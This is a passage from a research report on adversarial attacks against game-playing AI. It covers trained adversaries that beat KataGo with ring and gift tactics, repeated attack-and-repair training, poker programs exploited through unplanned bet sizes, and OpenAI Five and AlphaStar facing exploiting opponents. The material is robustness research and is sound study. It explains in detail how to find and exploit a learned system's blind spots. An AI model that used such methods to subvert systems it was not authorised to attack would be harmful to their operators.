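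This would be easy to test, because KataGo's analysis program reports the predicted error for any position and FAR AI offers the games for download. If the predicted error is higher in the ten moves before KataGo's last chance to save the ring than in equally one-sided positions without a ring, it could serve as a warning. If not, it only identifies kinds of fight that the network has already learned to rate as difficult.

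### Other warning signals

A simpler method is to compare the value network's initial estimate with the estimate after the search. AutoGo, a website where people can play against a Go program, displays both numbers for each of the best moves, so users can see where the search changed the evaluation. In the cyclic-attack games, however, both numbers would usually have been close to 99% until the search found the capture, and by then the win probability itself was already falling.

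Developers can also train several networks and look for positions on which they disagree. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), an overview of research on uncertainty, describes methods that use such disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. This should help when each network fills a gap in its training differently. It would probably not have helped much with rings, because separately trained Go programs make the same mistake with them.

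Raising an alarm whenever a position looks unlike a program's training games would produce many false alarms, since Leela's evaluations were nearly always consistent on chess boards with randomly placed pieces. Comparing a complete ring with a broken one, as Wang and colleagues did, is a more specific test. But someone has to know about rings to think of it, so it cannot detect undiscovered weaknesses.

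Most recent work on uncertainty in AlphaZero-style programs aims to improve training rather than to warn users during a game. The 2025 overview describes adding estimates of epistemic uncertainty to Monte Carlo tree search so that the program explores more where its estimates are uncertain. It also concludes that the existing methods work in practice for programs that learn by trial and error but lack a sound theoretical basis.

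*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) describes a training method that finds positions where replaying the game is likely to change the result. The program plays extra games from those positions, starting with moves that the search ranked just below its first choice, and combines the results into a more reliable target for the value network than a single win or loss. This should help where copies of the program sometimes win and sometimes lose. But if they all miss the same capture, they will keep getting the same result and the position will look certain.

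Trying only the program's top three runners-up is another limitation. When a deeper search changed the program's preferred move, the new move was one of those three in 79% of cases. Trying them is therefore efficient, but it misses the other 21%, which are more likely to include moves the program did not expect at all.

Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and Jalilvand (2026), in *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go*, add a separate "belief" output to the network. This output acts as a critic, filtering out moves that the policy network rates too confidently. They aim to play well on an ordinary graphics card, where a long search would be too slow. They report more wins without search and fewer confident mistakes. To show that the critic can also recognise unfamiliar positions, they would need to test it on a weakness that was missing from its training, such as large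 rings. If the critic learns from the same self-play games as the rest of the network, it may well have the same gaps.

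## Have more training, deeper search or new network designs removed the failures?

A program that cannot detect errors in its evaluation will keep losing in the same way until its developers change it. Go developers have tried longer self-play, deeper search, training on the positions that caused the losses, and a different type of neural network. Each helps somewhat, but none has yet produced a program that withstood new adversaries trained to beat it.

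### More self-play

David Silver expected self-play to remove the errors if it went on long enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver*, he recalls that before the match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo developed a delusion in about one game in five, and the error would last for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far better than any human when it had no delusion, but the opposite was true when it had one.

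Just before the match, each team member held up fingers to show how many games they expected to win. Silver held up four. If each game has an independent 20% chance of a delusion, and a delusion always loses the game, the chance of exactly one loss in five games is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. The chance of no losses is 33%, so on the team's own figures, at least one result like game 4 was more likely than not.

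However, the team could not always tell a delusion from a correct estimate. In game 5 they were convinced that AlphaGo was misjudging the position again, and realised only in the last few moves that its estimate had been right.

Silver's remedy relies on self-play. If a program rates a position as winning and then loses from it, training on the result corrects the evaluation. DeepMind had collected 100 positions in which AlphaGo suffered from delusions. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM, Silver reports that AlphaZero judged all 100 correctly by the end of its training. Asked whether this had needed any special training, he credited ordinary trial and error. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

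This is good evidence that longer self-play repaired the errors DeepMind knew about, but much weaker evidence that AlphaZero had no delusions of its own. The 100 positions were ones where an older program had made mistakes, so if none of them contained a large ring, AlphaZero could have judged all 100 correctly and still misjudged every ring. The repeatable order of the corrections is also a reason for caution, because if separate training runs learn the same things in the same order, they will probably also have the same gaps when training stops. That would fit David Wu's finding that several separately trained Go programs all misjudged rings.

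Lex Fridman asked whether correcting old errors creates new ones. Silver agreed that it does, but argued that the program still makes progress overall. If it could store a separate value for every position in a table, repeated self-improvement would eventually lead to perfect play. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many for any table. A neural network has to use the same weights for all of them, and it trains on only a tiny fraction of them.

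Silver also predicted that AlphaZero, run with more computing power, would beat the old version 100 games to 0, and that the same would happen again a few years later. Such matches measure average strength. Even if he is right, they would not reveal a weakness that both versions share, since neither would have learned to exploit it.

The later attacks test his remedy more directly, and they count against it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues, reports that KataGo had trained for about 21,700 processor-days when the cyclic adversary beat it. Timbers and colleagues' attacker also won most of its games against AlphaZero, although AlphaZero used only 800 visits per move. More self-play may eventually remove these errors, but only if it produces attacks on rings of stones often enough for the system to learn from them.

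### Deeper search

A program can also play better without changing its network if it searches longer. KataGo's results against the original cyclic adversary improved only slowly as it searched more. Tseng and colleagues list a 97% win rate for the adversary when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when it used ten million, nearly 2,500 times as many.

KataGo's win rate against the adversary rose from 3% to 28% when its search increased from 4,096 to ten million visits per move. That gain is equivalent to about 440 Elo points, or roughly 40 for each of the just over 11 doublings in search. The same increase would help much more in ordinary games, where KataGo's training site estimates that doubling a network's speed may be worth 150 to 250 Elo points. The comparison is rough, because the site's ratings come from games with hundreds of visits per move, and each doubling probably adds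 less in longer searches.

Tseng and colleagues made a more careful comparison with the repaired networks described below. They had each network play a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search, and measured how many visits the network needed to win. Each network needed more visits to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its copy, even though the adversaries were much weaker at normal Go.

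The reason is that averaging removes some kinds of error and leaves others. Suppose each evaluation in the tree is wrong by a shared error B, which is the same everywhere, plus an independent error with a typical size of s. The average of n evaluations is then wrong by

B, give or take s / √n

If s is 20 percentage points, 100 visits reduce the independent part of the error to 2 points, and 10,000 visits reduce it to 0.2. The shared part stays at B however many visits there are. Every position before the capture contains the same ring, so the value network makes nearly the same error in all of them. The search gets correct values to average in only when it reaches positions where the ring is gone or nearly gone.

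Detecting the capture earlier takes many more visits. KataGo's last chance to save the ring came on average two moves earlier in its losses with ten million visits than in those with 1,600. If that difference shows how much further ahead the search could detect the capture, then looking two moves further took 6,250 times as many visits, or about 79 times as many for each move. A search that concentrated on the ring would need far fewer visits, but nothing directs KataGo's search there while it gives moves all over the board a 99% chance of winning.

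This also suggests that a moderate search should find the trap if it closes within a few moves, or if the network misjudges only some of the positions leading to it. The pass attack stopped working at 32 visits, and several of the newer attacks fail at a few thousand.

### Training on the positions that KataGo loses

Go programs have had blind spots in normal play too. For example, several misplayed the flying dagger, a very complicated opening pattern in the corner. According to FAR AI's *Vision transformer*, KataGo's developers trained it on manually constructed positions to correct these mistakes.

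The training games with rings that Wu introduced in December 2022 used the same method. The opponent had a realistic chance of capturing the ring, so the results could contradict the value network's 99% estimate. The share of training games with such positions later grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other arrangements that KataGo misjudged.

KataGo's surprise weighting could not have solved the problem alone, because it depends on the search disagreeing with the priors. A common way to measure the disagreement is

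Σ π log(π / p)

where p is a move's prior and π is its share of the visits. Suppose one move saves the ring and has a prior of 1%, and treat all the other moves as one alternative. If the search gives the saving move 60% of the visits, the measure is about 2.1. If the search also gives it 1%, the measure is zero, exactly as in a position that KataGo understands perfectly. Starting some games with a ring close to capture should bring the danger within reach of the search, and surprise weighting can then add to the effect.

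FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that a repaired KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. With 100,000 visits, KataGo still lost seven of 40 games. The adversary used much the same trick, but it now built the ring in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

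By December 2023, KataGo had trained on rings for a year, and its strongest network never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker further against successive KataGo networks. The attacker beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, building nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that KataGo's training on rings had blocked many versions of the attack, forcing the attacker to specialise in one that still worked.

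The researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone next to one of its stones inside the adversary's dead group, and the adversary captures both. KataGo can't capture the adversary's new stone in return, because that would restore the board to its position before the gift, and the positional superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This gives the adversary time to make two eyes and bring its dead group back to life.

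FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes one of these games. KataGo's win probability had reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this did no harm, and did so several more times. After the adversary made an eye nearby, KataGo offered two more at move 344, which let the adversary's group at the top live. KataGo made the same mistake on the left at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

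The gift attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, a superhuman setting by the team's estimate, but it did much worse against longer searches. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network has an input marking the moves they forbid. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged these positions. Years of self-play and a year of special training on rings had not removed the error by the time someone trained an adversary that found it.

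In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training, and the repair again worked against the attacks it targeted. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, starting from the one of May 2023. It makes a larger, longer ring, and it beat the repaired network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the processor time used to train the KataGo network. The adversary's win rate was still rising when the team stopped training because the games needed too much computation. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained specifically against that network. The larger ring therefore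 exploits an old weakness that the earlier attacks had not used.

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had copied the original attack, learned these attacks as well. His gift attack worked only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He succeeded with the narrow ring attack at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts, but he beat the December network at 4,096 visits with the larger ring on his third try.

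Pelrine's difficulties with the narrow attack show how an attacker can get past the search. In many of the failed games, he completed the ring, but KataGo saved it at the last moment. He eventually won with a final threat that cut off a valuable part of KataGo's group, a natural move in any game, and also reduced the ring's liberties. KataGo avoided the reply that would have lost the ring at once. It could still have saved the ring by capturing some of Pelrine's stones inside, but it played elsewhere.

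### Repeated attack and repair

Wu was maintaining a program for general use, so he gave only a tiny share of KataGo's training to these positions. Tseng and colleagues took the idea further. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and trained it against the original adversary until the network's win rate levelled off. They then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated the process for nine rounds.

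In each round of retraining, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its general strength. It learned from these games instead of positions prepared by an expert, so the method did not require anyone to understand the weakness. The training data still included games from all the previous rounds, so KataGo also kept what it had learned earlier.

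Each repaired network, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary, and it could beat the older adversaries too. It rarely won every game, even though the adversary played very bad Go, and it often still lost when it used very little search.

The adversaries kept finding variations on the same attack. One built a small living group inside the ring, and the next built a very large one. Later ones enclosed their own territory and let KataGo come in and cut off a group, or used one or more kos inside the ring. The last adversary tended to use a small diamond of stones. A human who knew how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop the others, but what KataGo learned about one shape did not reliably carry over to the next.

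The final network lost 59% of its games to the last adversary at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. To test it against attackers that had not been through all nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries. One started from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to attack rings, and the other from the finished original. Both won most of their games when the final network used 512 visits, but very few when it used 4,096.

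The table lists the new attacks on repaired networks. The last column gives the adversary's training, including any inherited from earlier adversaries, as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | New attack | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring at the side | – | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
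| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a small diamond | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the early adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the original adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The repairs clearly made KataGo harder to beat with long searches. The two attacks in the bottom rows did well at 512 visits but won almost no games at 4,096, whereas the original attack on the unrepaired network still won most games at ten million. But one adversary's low win rate is weak evidence about how the next will do, and even the original adversary learned to beat long searches only late in its training. The adversary marked with the small diamond succeeded at 65,536 visits after training only against networks using up to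 512.

With little search, the repairs did not even delay an adversary in learning to beat the network. The adversary that started from the early version was winning over 60% of games against the final network at 256 visits after about 500 processor-days of training. The original adversary had taken longer to do as well against the unrepaired network.

Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program human-robust if a player of ordinary skill, taking over at well-chosen moments but without hindsight, could not consistently get a much better result. None of the repaired networks met even the weakest version of this standard. An amateur facing the ring attacks in the paper's examples could capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring.

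The nine rounds also weakened KataGo's normal play. The final network lost 66% of its games against the original 2022 network, with 4,096 visits for each, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. Playing well and resisting attacks don't fundamentally conflict, because perfect play in Go would beat every opponent. But a network has limited capacity and training time, and a developer who wants the strongest program for everyday use may not want to use them to resist attacks.

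Tseng and colleagues suggest that their method could still close the remaining gaps if finding attacks took less computation, because the network could then train on a greater variety of them. Over the nine rounds, repairing the network took only 282 processor-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. Their suggestion is plausible, because each repair worked against the attacks used to train it. But after nine rounds the network still had not learned a general rule for rings, and nobody knows how many more variations it would have to see.

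### A network without convolutions

If KataGo misjudges rings only because convolutional networks count liberties twice, as Wu suggested, a different type of network might solve the problem without special training.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, which divided the board into two-by-two squares of points. In each layer, every square could use information from every other square directly, without that information passing through the squares in between. The program took the same inputs as KataGo, produced the same outputs and learned only from games against itself.

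It became very strong when given a lot of search. The team estimated that it played at the level of the best professionals with 32,768 visits per move. With 65,536 visits, it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, but lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after misplaying the flying dagger opening. It won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid that opening. It had not trained on KataGo's special positions, and self-play alone had left the same gap.

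The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits. The team found that the transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where information has a much shorter distance to travel.

This rules out convolutions as the only cause. Whether architecture makes any difference is less clear, because the transformer had 16 layers and trained for 563 processor-days, under 3% of the 2022 KataGo network's total. The attack also took a lot of computing by comparison, with about 409 processor-days of extra training for the adversary, nearly three-quarters of the transformer's total. Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer or another design might handle rings. They also cite a study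 of ResTNet, a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. ResTNet beat a convolutional network of similar size and made fewer mistakes on a set of ring positions, but it still made some.

Of the possible causes that remain, Tseng and colleagues most suspect self-play, which gives a program little reason to explore attacks that neither side considers. DeepMind instead trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in a league of varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues mention this as a promising alternative for Go but did not test it. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an adversary attacks it, so that the attacker could no longer practise against a fixed network.

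### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. In May 2024, its developers began releasing a larger type of network that was considerably stronger than the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked. Tseng's team left it out because their attack software would have needed more engineering work to run it. According to KataGo's training site, the project began using an even larger network for self-play in April 2026 and released its first official version with transformer networks on 29 July. Self-play started moving to transformers in late August, and one of them is now the highest-rated network on the site.

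Nobody appears to have published tests of the gift or ring attacks on the networks from 2025 and 2026. The site's ratings don't measure how well these networks resist the attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them is an adversary trained to exploit the others.

Some evidence suggests that the problem remains. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which offers specially trained networks for download, says that work on blind spots was continuing through 2025. It also says that Go networks in general have trouble with very large groups and capturing races, and that small networks are particularly weak at them. A ring attack creates exactly these situations. The page gives no error rates, so it does not show how much the main networks have improved.

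The new networks also combine remedies that researchers have tested only separately. Tseng and colleagues' 2024 transformer had no special training on rings, and the tested KataGo networks that did were all convolutional. KataGo's current transformers presumably benefit from both the new design and years of added attack positions, and they have had far more training than the 2024 transformer. They could be much harder to attack, but their strength in normal games doesn't guarantee it.

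Replaying the old attacks against the 2026 transformers would be a useful start, but a good result would prove little, since every repaired network so far has passed a test of that kind. It would be more convincing to train new adversaries against the transformers, starting from several of the old ones, and to test the transformers at both 4,096 and 65,536 visits. The larger-ring adversary needed only 293 processor-days of extra training to beat the May 2024 network, although each game against a bigger network would take more computation.

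## How do programs cope with surprise in poker and video games?

In no-limit poker, one kind of surprise occurs when the opponent bets an amount that is not on the short list of bet sizes the program has prepared answers to. This kind of surprise can be defined exactly, whereas nobody can list in advance the positions that a Go program has failed to learn.

Most of the research uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the big blind from one player and the small blind, half as large, from the other. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages of three, one and one. The players bet before the first shared cards and again after each stage. On each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all of their remaining chips. If nobody folds, the best five-card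 hand wins.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) puts the number of decision points in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10¹⁶¹. Poker programs therefore first solve a smaller version, called an abstraction, which allows only a few bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. The solution, called the blueprint, guides the program's play in the full game.

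The blueprint approximates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A strategy's exploitability is its average loss, across both seats, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Researchers measure it in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of a big blind and a small blind.

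### Rounding to a planned bet

For years the usual answer to an unplanned bet was to treat it as one of the planned sizes on either side. Suppose the opponent bets x, as a fraction of the pot, and the nearest planned sizes are A below and B above. The pseudo-harmonic formula, which Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, describes, gives the probability of treating the bet as A:

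f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

With planned bets of half the pot and the whole pot, a bet of 0.8 of the pot gives

f(0.8) = (0.2 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.8) = 1/3

The program responds as if to a half-pot bet one time in three and as if to a full-pot bet the other two times.

The formula comes from simplified poker games, and a short calculation shows why it makes sense. A bluff of x times the pot wins the pot if the opponent folds and loses x times the pot if the opponent calls. It breaks even when the opponent calls with probability 1/(1 + x), which is 67% for a half-pot bet, 50% for a full-pot bet and 55.6% for a bet of 0.8 times the pot. If a program facing the 0.8 bet treats it as a half-pot bet a third of the time and as a full-pot bet otherwise, it calls 55.6% of the time, which matches the break-even rate.

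Rounding causes trouble later in the hand, because the program continues with a plan made for a pot of a different size. Ganzfried helped build Claudico, which played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals in 2015 and lost about 92 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. Because of rounding, it was following a plan for a smaller pot, to which it would have contributed only about 7,000.

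The difference made a bad fold look reasonable. If the opponent had bet everything, calling would have cost 10,000 chips for a final pot of 40,000, so Claudico would have needed more than a 25% chance of winning. It had about a 33% chance against the hand its opponent held. With only 7,000 chips already in, the same call would have cost 13,000 and required a 32.5% chance.

In another hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's plan. Claudico treated this as a call, though its formula gave that only about a 3% chance. It later folded a good hand after putting in about three-quarters of its chips. Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, reviewed both hands with Ganzfried and agreed that the folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size the plan assumed. He seemed to consider this misreading of bet sizes Claudico's biggest weakness. Either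 mistake was unlikely in any one hand, but an opponent who knows about the problem can keep choosing bets that cause it.

### How much a tailored opponent can win

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) estimates how much a program could lose to an opponent designed to beat it, which its losses to professionals do not show. The paper uses a simple attacking program that can look up how the victim would play each possible hand, much as the Go adversary could query KataGo's network. After every action by the victim, the attacker updates the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the victim might hold. It then chooses the action that would win the most if both players only checked or called from then on.

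This attacker looks only one action ahead, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The table gives these winnings in mbb per hand. The attacker chose its bets only in the last two rounds. The middle column shows its winnings when it could fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, and the right-hand column shows them when it had 56 bet sizes.

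| Victim | Pot-size and all-in bets only | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program with no grouping of cards | −536 | 2,403 |

The first four programs had all entered the main annual computer poker competition, and Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in 2016. They lost less than 20 mbb per hand to the other leading programs, but each lost over 3,000 mbb per hand to the attacker. They would have lost less than a quarter as much against the attacker by folding every hand.

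Most of the loss in those four results came from treating different hands as identical, not from rounding, because it was already there when the attacker used bets that the programs had almost certainly planned for. The program in the last row shows the effect of rounding separately, because it distinguished every hand but planned for only pot-size and all-in bets. Against opponents limited to those bets, it could lose at most 90 mbb, and it beat Lisý and Bowling's simple attacker. The same attacker won 2,403 mbb when it could use other bet sizes.

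That figure is for a version that always rounded to the same planned bet. Choosing randomly between the neighbouring sizes, as the pseudo-harmonic formula does, reduced the loss only to about 1,981. Even with just a minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and an all-in bet, the attacker won 1,849 from the version with fixed rounding.

### Solving the rest of the hand again

A program could instead respond to an unplanned bet by working out a new strategy for the rest of the hand. A Go program does something similar every turn by searching forward from the current position. Hidden cards make this harder in poker, as a small game from Brown and Sandholm shows.

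Player 1 sees the result of a coin flip and can either sell the coin or play. Selling wins Player 1 $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses the result without seeing it. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

If Player 2 guesses heads with probability q, playing is worth 1 − 2q to Player 1 with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. At q = 25%, these values are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as selling, so Player 1 cannot gain by playing. If the selling prices are swapped, the best q becomes 75%. Player 2's best guess therefore depends on what Player 1 could have earned by selling, even though Player 1 has already chosen to play. A program that searched only from the guess onward would miss this.

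One shortcut is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose that in the blueprint Player 1 plays three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Heads is then more likely whenever Player 1 plays, so Player 2 always guesses heads. A real opponent can exploit this by selling every head for $0.50 and playing every tail for $1. In Brown and Sandholm's tests on smaller forms of poker, the shortcut usually worked well, but in one case it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb.

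Their safer method adds a choice to the part of the game that the program solves again. With each hand it might hold, the opponent can either continue or take a fixed payoff equal to that hand's estimated value at this point. If a new strategy is too weak against some hand, the simulated opponent continues with that hand and the program's result gets worse. The calculation therefore has to find a strategy that defends against every possible hand, however the opponent got there.

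If every estimated payoff is within Δ of its true value, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest possible without changing the rest of the blueprint. With estimates within 10 mbb, for example, it is at most 20 mbb above that minimum.

The blueprint has no values for what happens after an unplanned bet, so the program has to estimate them. It uses the value of each opposing hand just before the bet, assuming that the opponent makes only planned bets. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate these estimates are, but even a crude blueprint can give good ones. In one test game, perfect play would lose 37 mbb per hand. An abstraction 0.02% of the full game's size gave an estimate of 35 for that loss, even though the strategy it produced could lose 112.

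Brown and Sandholm tested the method on a single missing bet size. In a reduced form of hold'em, one player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, but the program's blueprint covered only 0.5 and 1. With pseudo-harmonic rounding, the program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb. Re-solving the rest of the hand after each 0.75 bet reduced it to 119. Even the shortcut that relies on the blueprint reduced it to 148 in this test.

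Re-solving to the end of a hand takes a lot of computation. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes a version that stops earlier and lets the simulated opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. If the program relied on a single fixed forecast of the opponent's later play, anyone who played differently could exploit it. In a test with the same missing bet size, the program became less exploitable as the simulated opponent was given more options.

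### Libratus against professionals

Brown and Sandholm used re-solving in Libratus, which played four top professionals over 20 days in January 2017. The program used no human games, according to their *Science* paper (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). It computed its blueprint by playing against itself and stored its strategy in tables rather than in a neural network.

Libratus learned by keeping a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy. Suppose that folding returns 0, calling returns 30 and raising returns −60, and the program currently chooses each a third of the time. Its average return is −10, so the regrets are +10, +40 and −50. The program then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret, so it folds 20% of the time, calls 80% and does not raise. As it repeats this over a huge number of simulated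 hands, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium of the abstraction.

During a match, Libratus followed this blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where the blueprint was very detailed. From the third round on, or earlier if little of the game remained, it re-solved the rest of the hand and did so again after every bet by its opponent. These calculations used the actual bet and the actual cards, with no rounding or grouping.

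A separate part of Libratus also improved the blueprint by calculating new branches for the most useful of the professionals' bets that it had not planned for. The professionals therefore could not count on a gap lasting through the match, whereas an attacker can keep using the same gap against a downloaded copy of KataGo.

Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands, a margin very unlikely to come from luck. It also surprised its opponents with very large bets, which were not part of top-level human poker at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

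The match did not measure Libratus's exploitability, because the full game is too large to calculate it exactly and four people cannot try every strategy. But the professionals had a financial incentive to look for weaknesses. Together with the measured improvement in the smaller game, the match result is strong evidence that re-solving fixed most of the problems caused by rounding.

### OpenAI Five in public matches

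OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Before the game, each team chooses five characters, called heroes, with different abilities. OpenAI Five started training from random weights, and OpenAI states that it used neither recorded human games nor search. When something unexpected happened, it could rely only on its network's immediate response.

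On 5 August 2018, OpenAI's Dota bot played a best-of-three match against five very strong players, four of them former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reports that the bot won the match but lost the third game, after the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's bot handily beat a team of professional Dota players*, the bot estimated its chances of winning the three games at 95%, 76.2% and 2.9% as each began.

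OpenAI Five started game 3 in a poor position that its opponents had designed, and its estimated chance of winning was low from the start. KataGo's estimate, by contrast, was still 99% when a ring of its stones was about to be captured. Three games are far too few to check OpenAI Five's calibration. If all three of its estimates were exactly right, there would be about a 70% chance of the favourite winning all three games.

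OpenAI had added the estimate in June to see what the network was predicting. A passage gwern quotes in *OpenAI Five Benchmark* explains that OpenAI then also used it to choose heroes, by looking ahead through possible choices for both teams. OpenAI Five therefore used a small tree search before the game, but none during play.

Later that month OpenAI Five lost two games to professional teams at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* describes a 51-minute loss to players from paiN, who started well, lost some ground, and then won with a series of strategic pushes. The second loss, to a team of Chinese stars, took 45 minutes. OpenAI called these games close and the earlier three one-sided. The two losses look more like ordinary defeats by better players than like the sudden collapses in Go.

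By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). That month it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. The Game Haus (2019) reports that OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning the first game rose to about 64% as soon as OG chose its first hero.

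The match allowed only 17 heroes, which kept many unfamiliar situations out of the game. Two teams of five can choose from 17 heroes in about 4.9 million ways, compared with about 19 million billion ways from all 115 heroes then in the game. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, warned that strategies learned with so few heroes may not carry over to the full game. He also thought the program played strangely, even though it won.

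OpenAI then let the public play against it online. GamesBeat reports that four teams beat it twice in a row, three teams won three games, and one team won ten. The games against human opponents totaled 10.7 years of play, about as much as its training produced every 12 minutes. The team with ten wins had probably found a strategy that worked repeatedly, although very skilled players could have won some of those games without one.

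In a statement quoted by PCGamesInsider.biz, OpenAI concluded that it could be more confident about making future AI systems "robust and hard to subvert". The event supports this for opponents who learn as they play, since so few of them won repeatedly. But one team's ten wins are a reason for caution, and a few days of public play is a much weaker test than an adversary trained on a million games.

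### AlphaStar and its league

In January 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar faced a human opponent who had a repeatable plan. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that neither can fully see. It had already beaten the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0 in an earlier match.

In a live game that month, MaNa flew a few strong units in a transport to the edge of AlphaStar's base. He withdrew them when AlphaStar's army came back to defend, and attacked again when the army left. AlphaStar kept turning its army around instead of leaving a suitable defence at home, which gave MaNa time to build an army that won the game.

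The harassment was only part of the reason for the loss. This new version of AlphaStar had trained for only about a week, and it had to move its view around the map as a person does. But its repeated response suggests that it adapted poorly during the game, because a human professional would normally change the defence after the first few attacks.

DeepMind had already trained AlphaStar against a varied population of opponents. For the version it published in *Nature* later in 2019, it gave some of those opponents the job of finding weaknesses. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) lists the members of this population, called the league, as main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main agents were the candidates for the finished program. The main exploiters trained to beat them, and the league exploiters looked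 for weaknesses shared across the league. Because the main agents kept playing against these opponents, successful tricks became part of their training.

DeepMind compared leagues with and without exploiters. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' ratings and made the league as a whole harder to exploit. Plain self-play also produced highly rated agents, but they were more likely to lose the ability to beat their earlier versions. The finished AlphaStar reached the top league on the game's public ladder.

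These comparisons favour the league, but all the exploiters came from the same training process. Repaired KataGo networks also did well against the adversaries they had trained with, then lost to new ones. A league covers more kinds of attack than a single adversary, but finding out whether it missed any would require an adversary trained after the league has finished.

### The Generals.io agent

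Straka and colleagues wanted to know whether a strong program needs a league. They trained a transformer on Generals.io, an online game in which two armies spread across a grid and each player tries to capture the other's base, called a general. Players see only their own squares and the neighbouring ones. Both move at the same time, twice a second.

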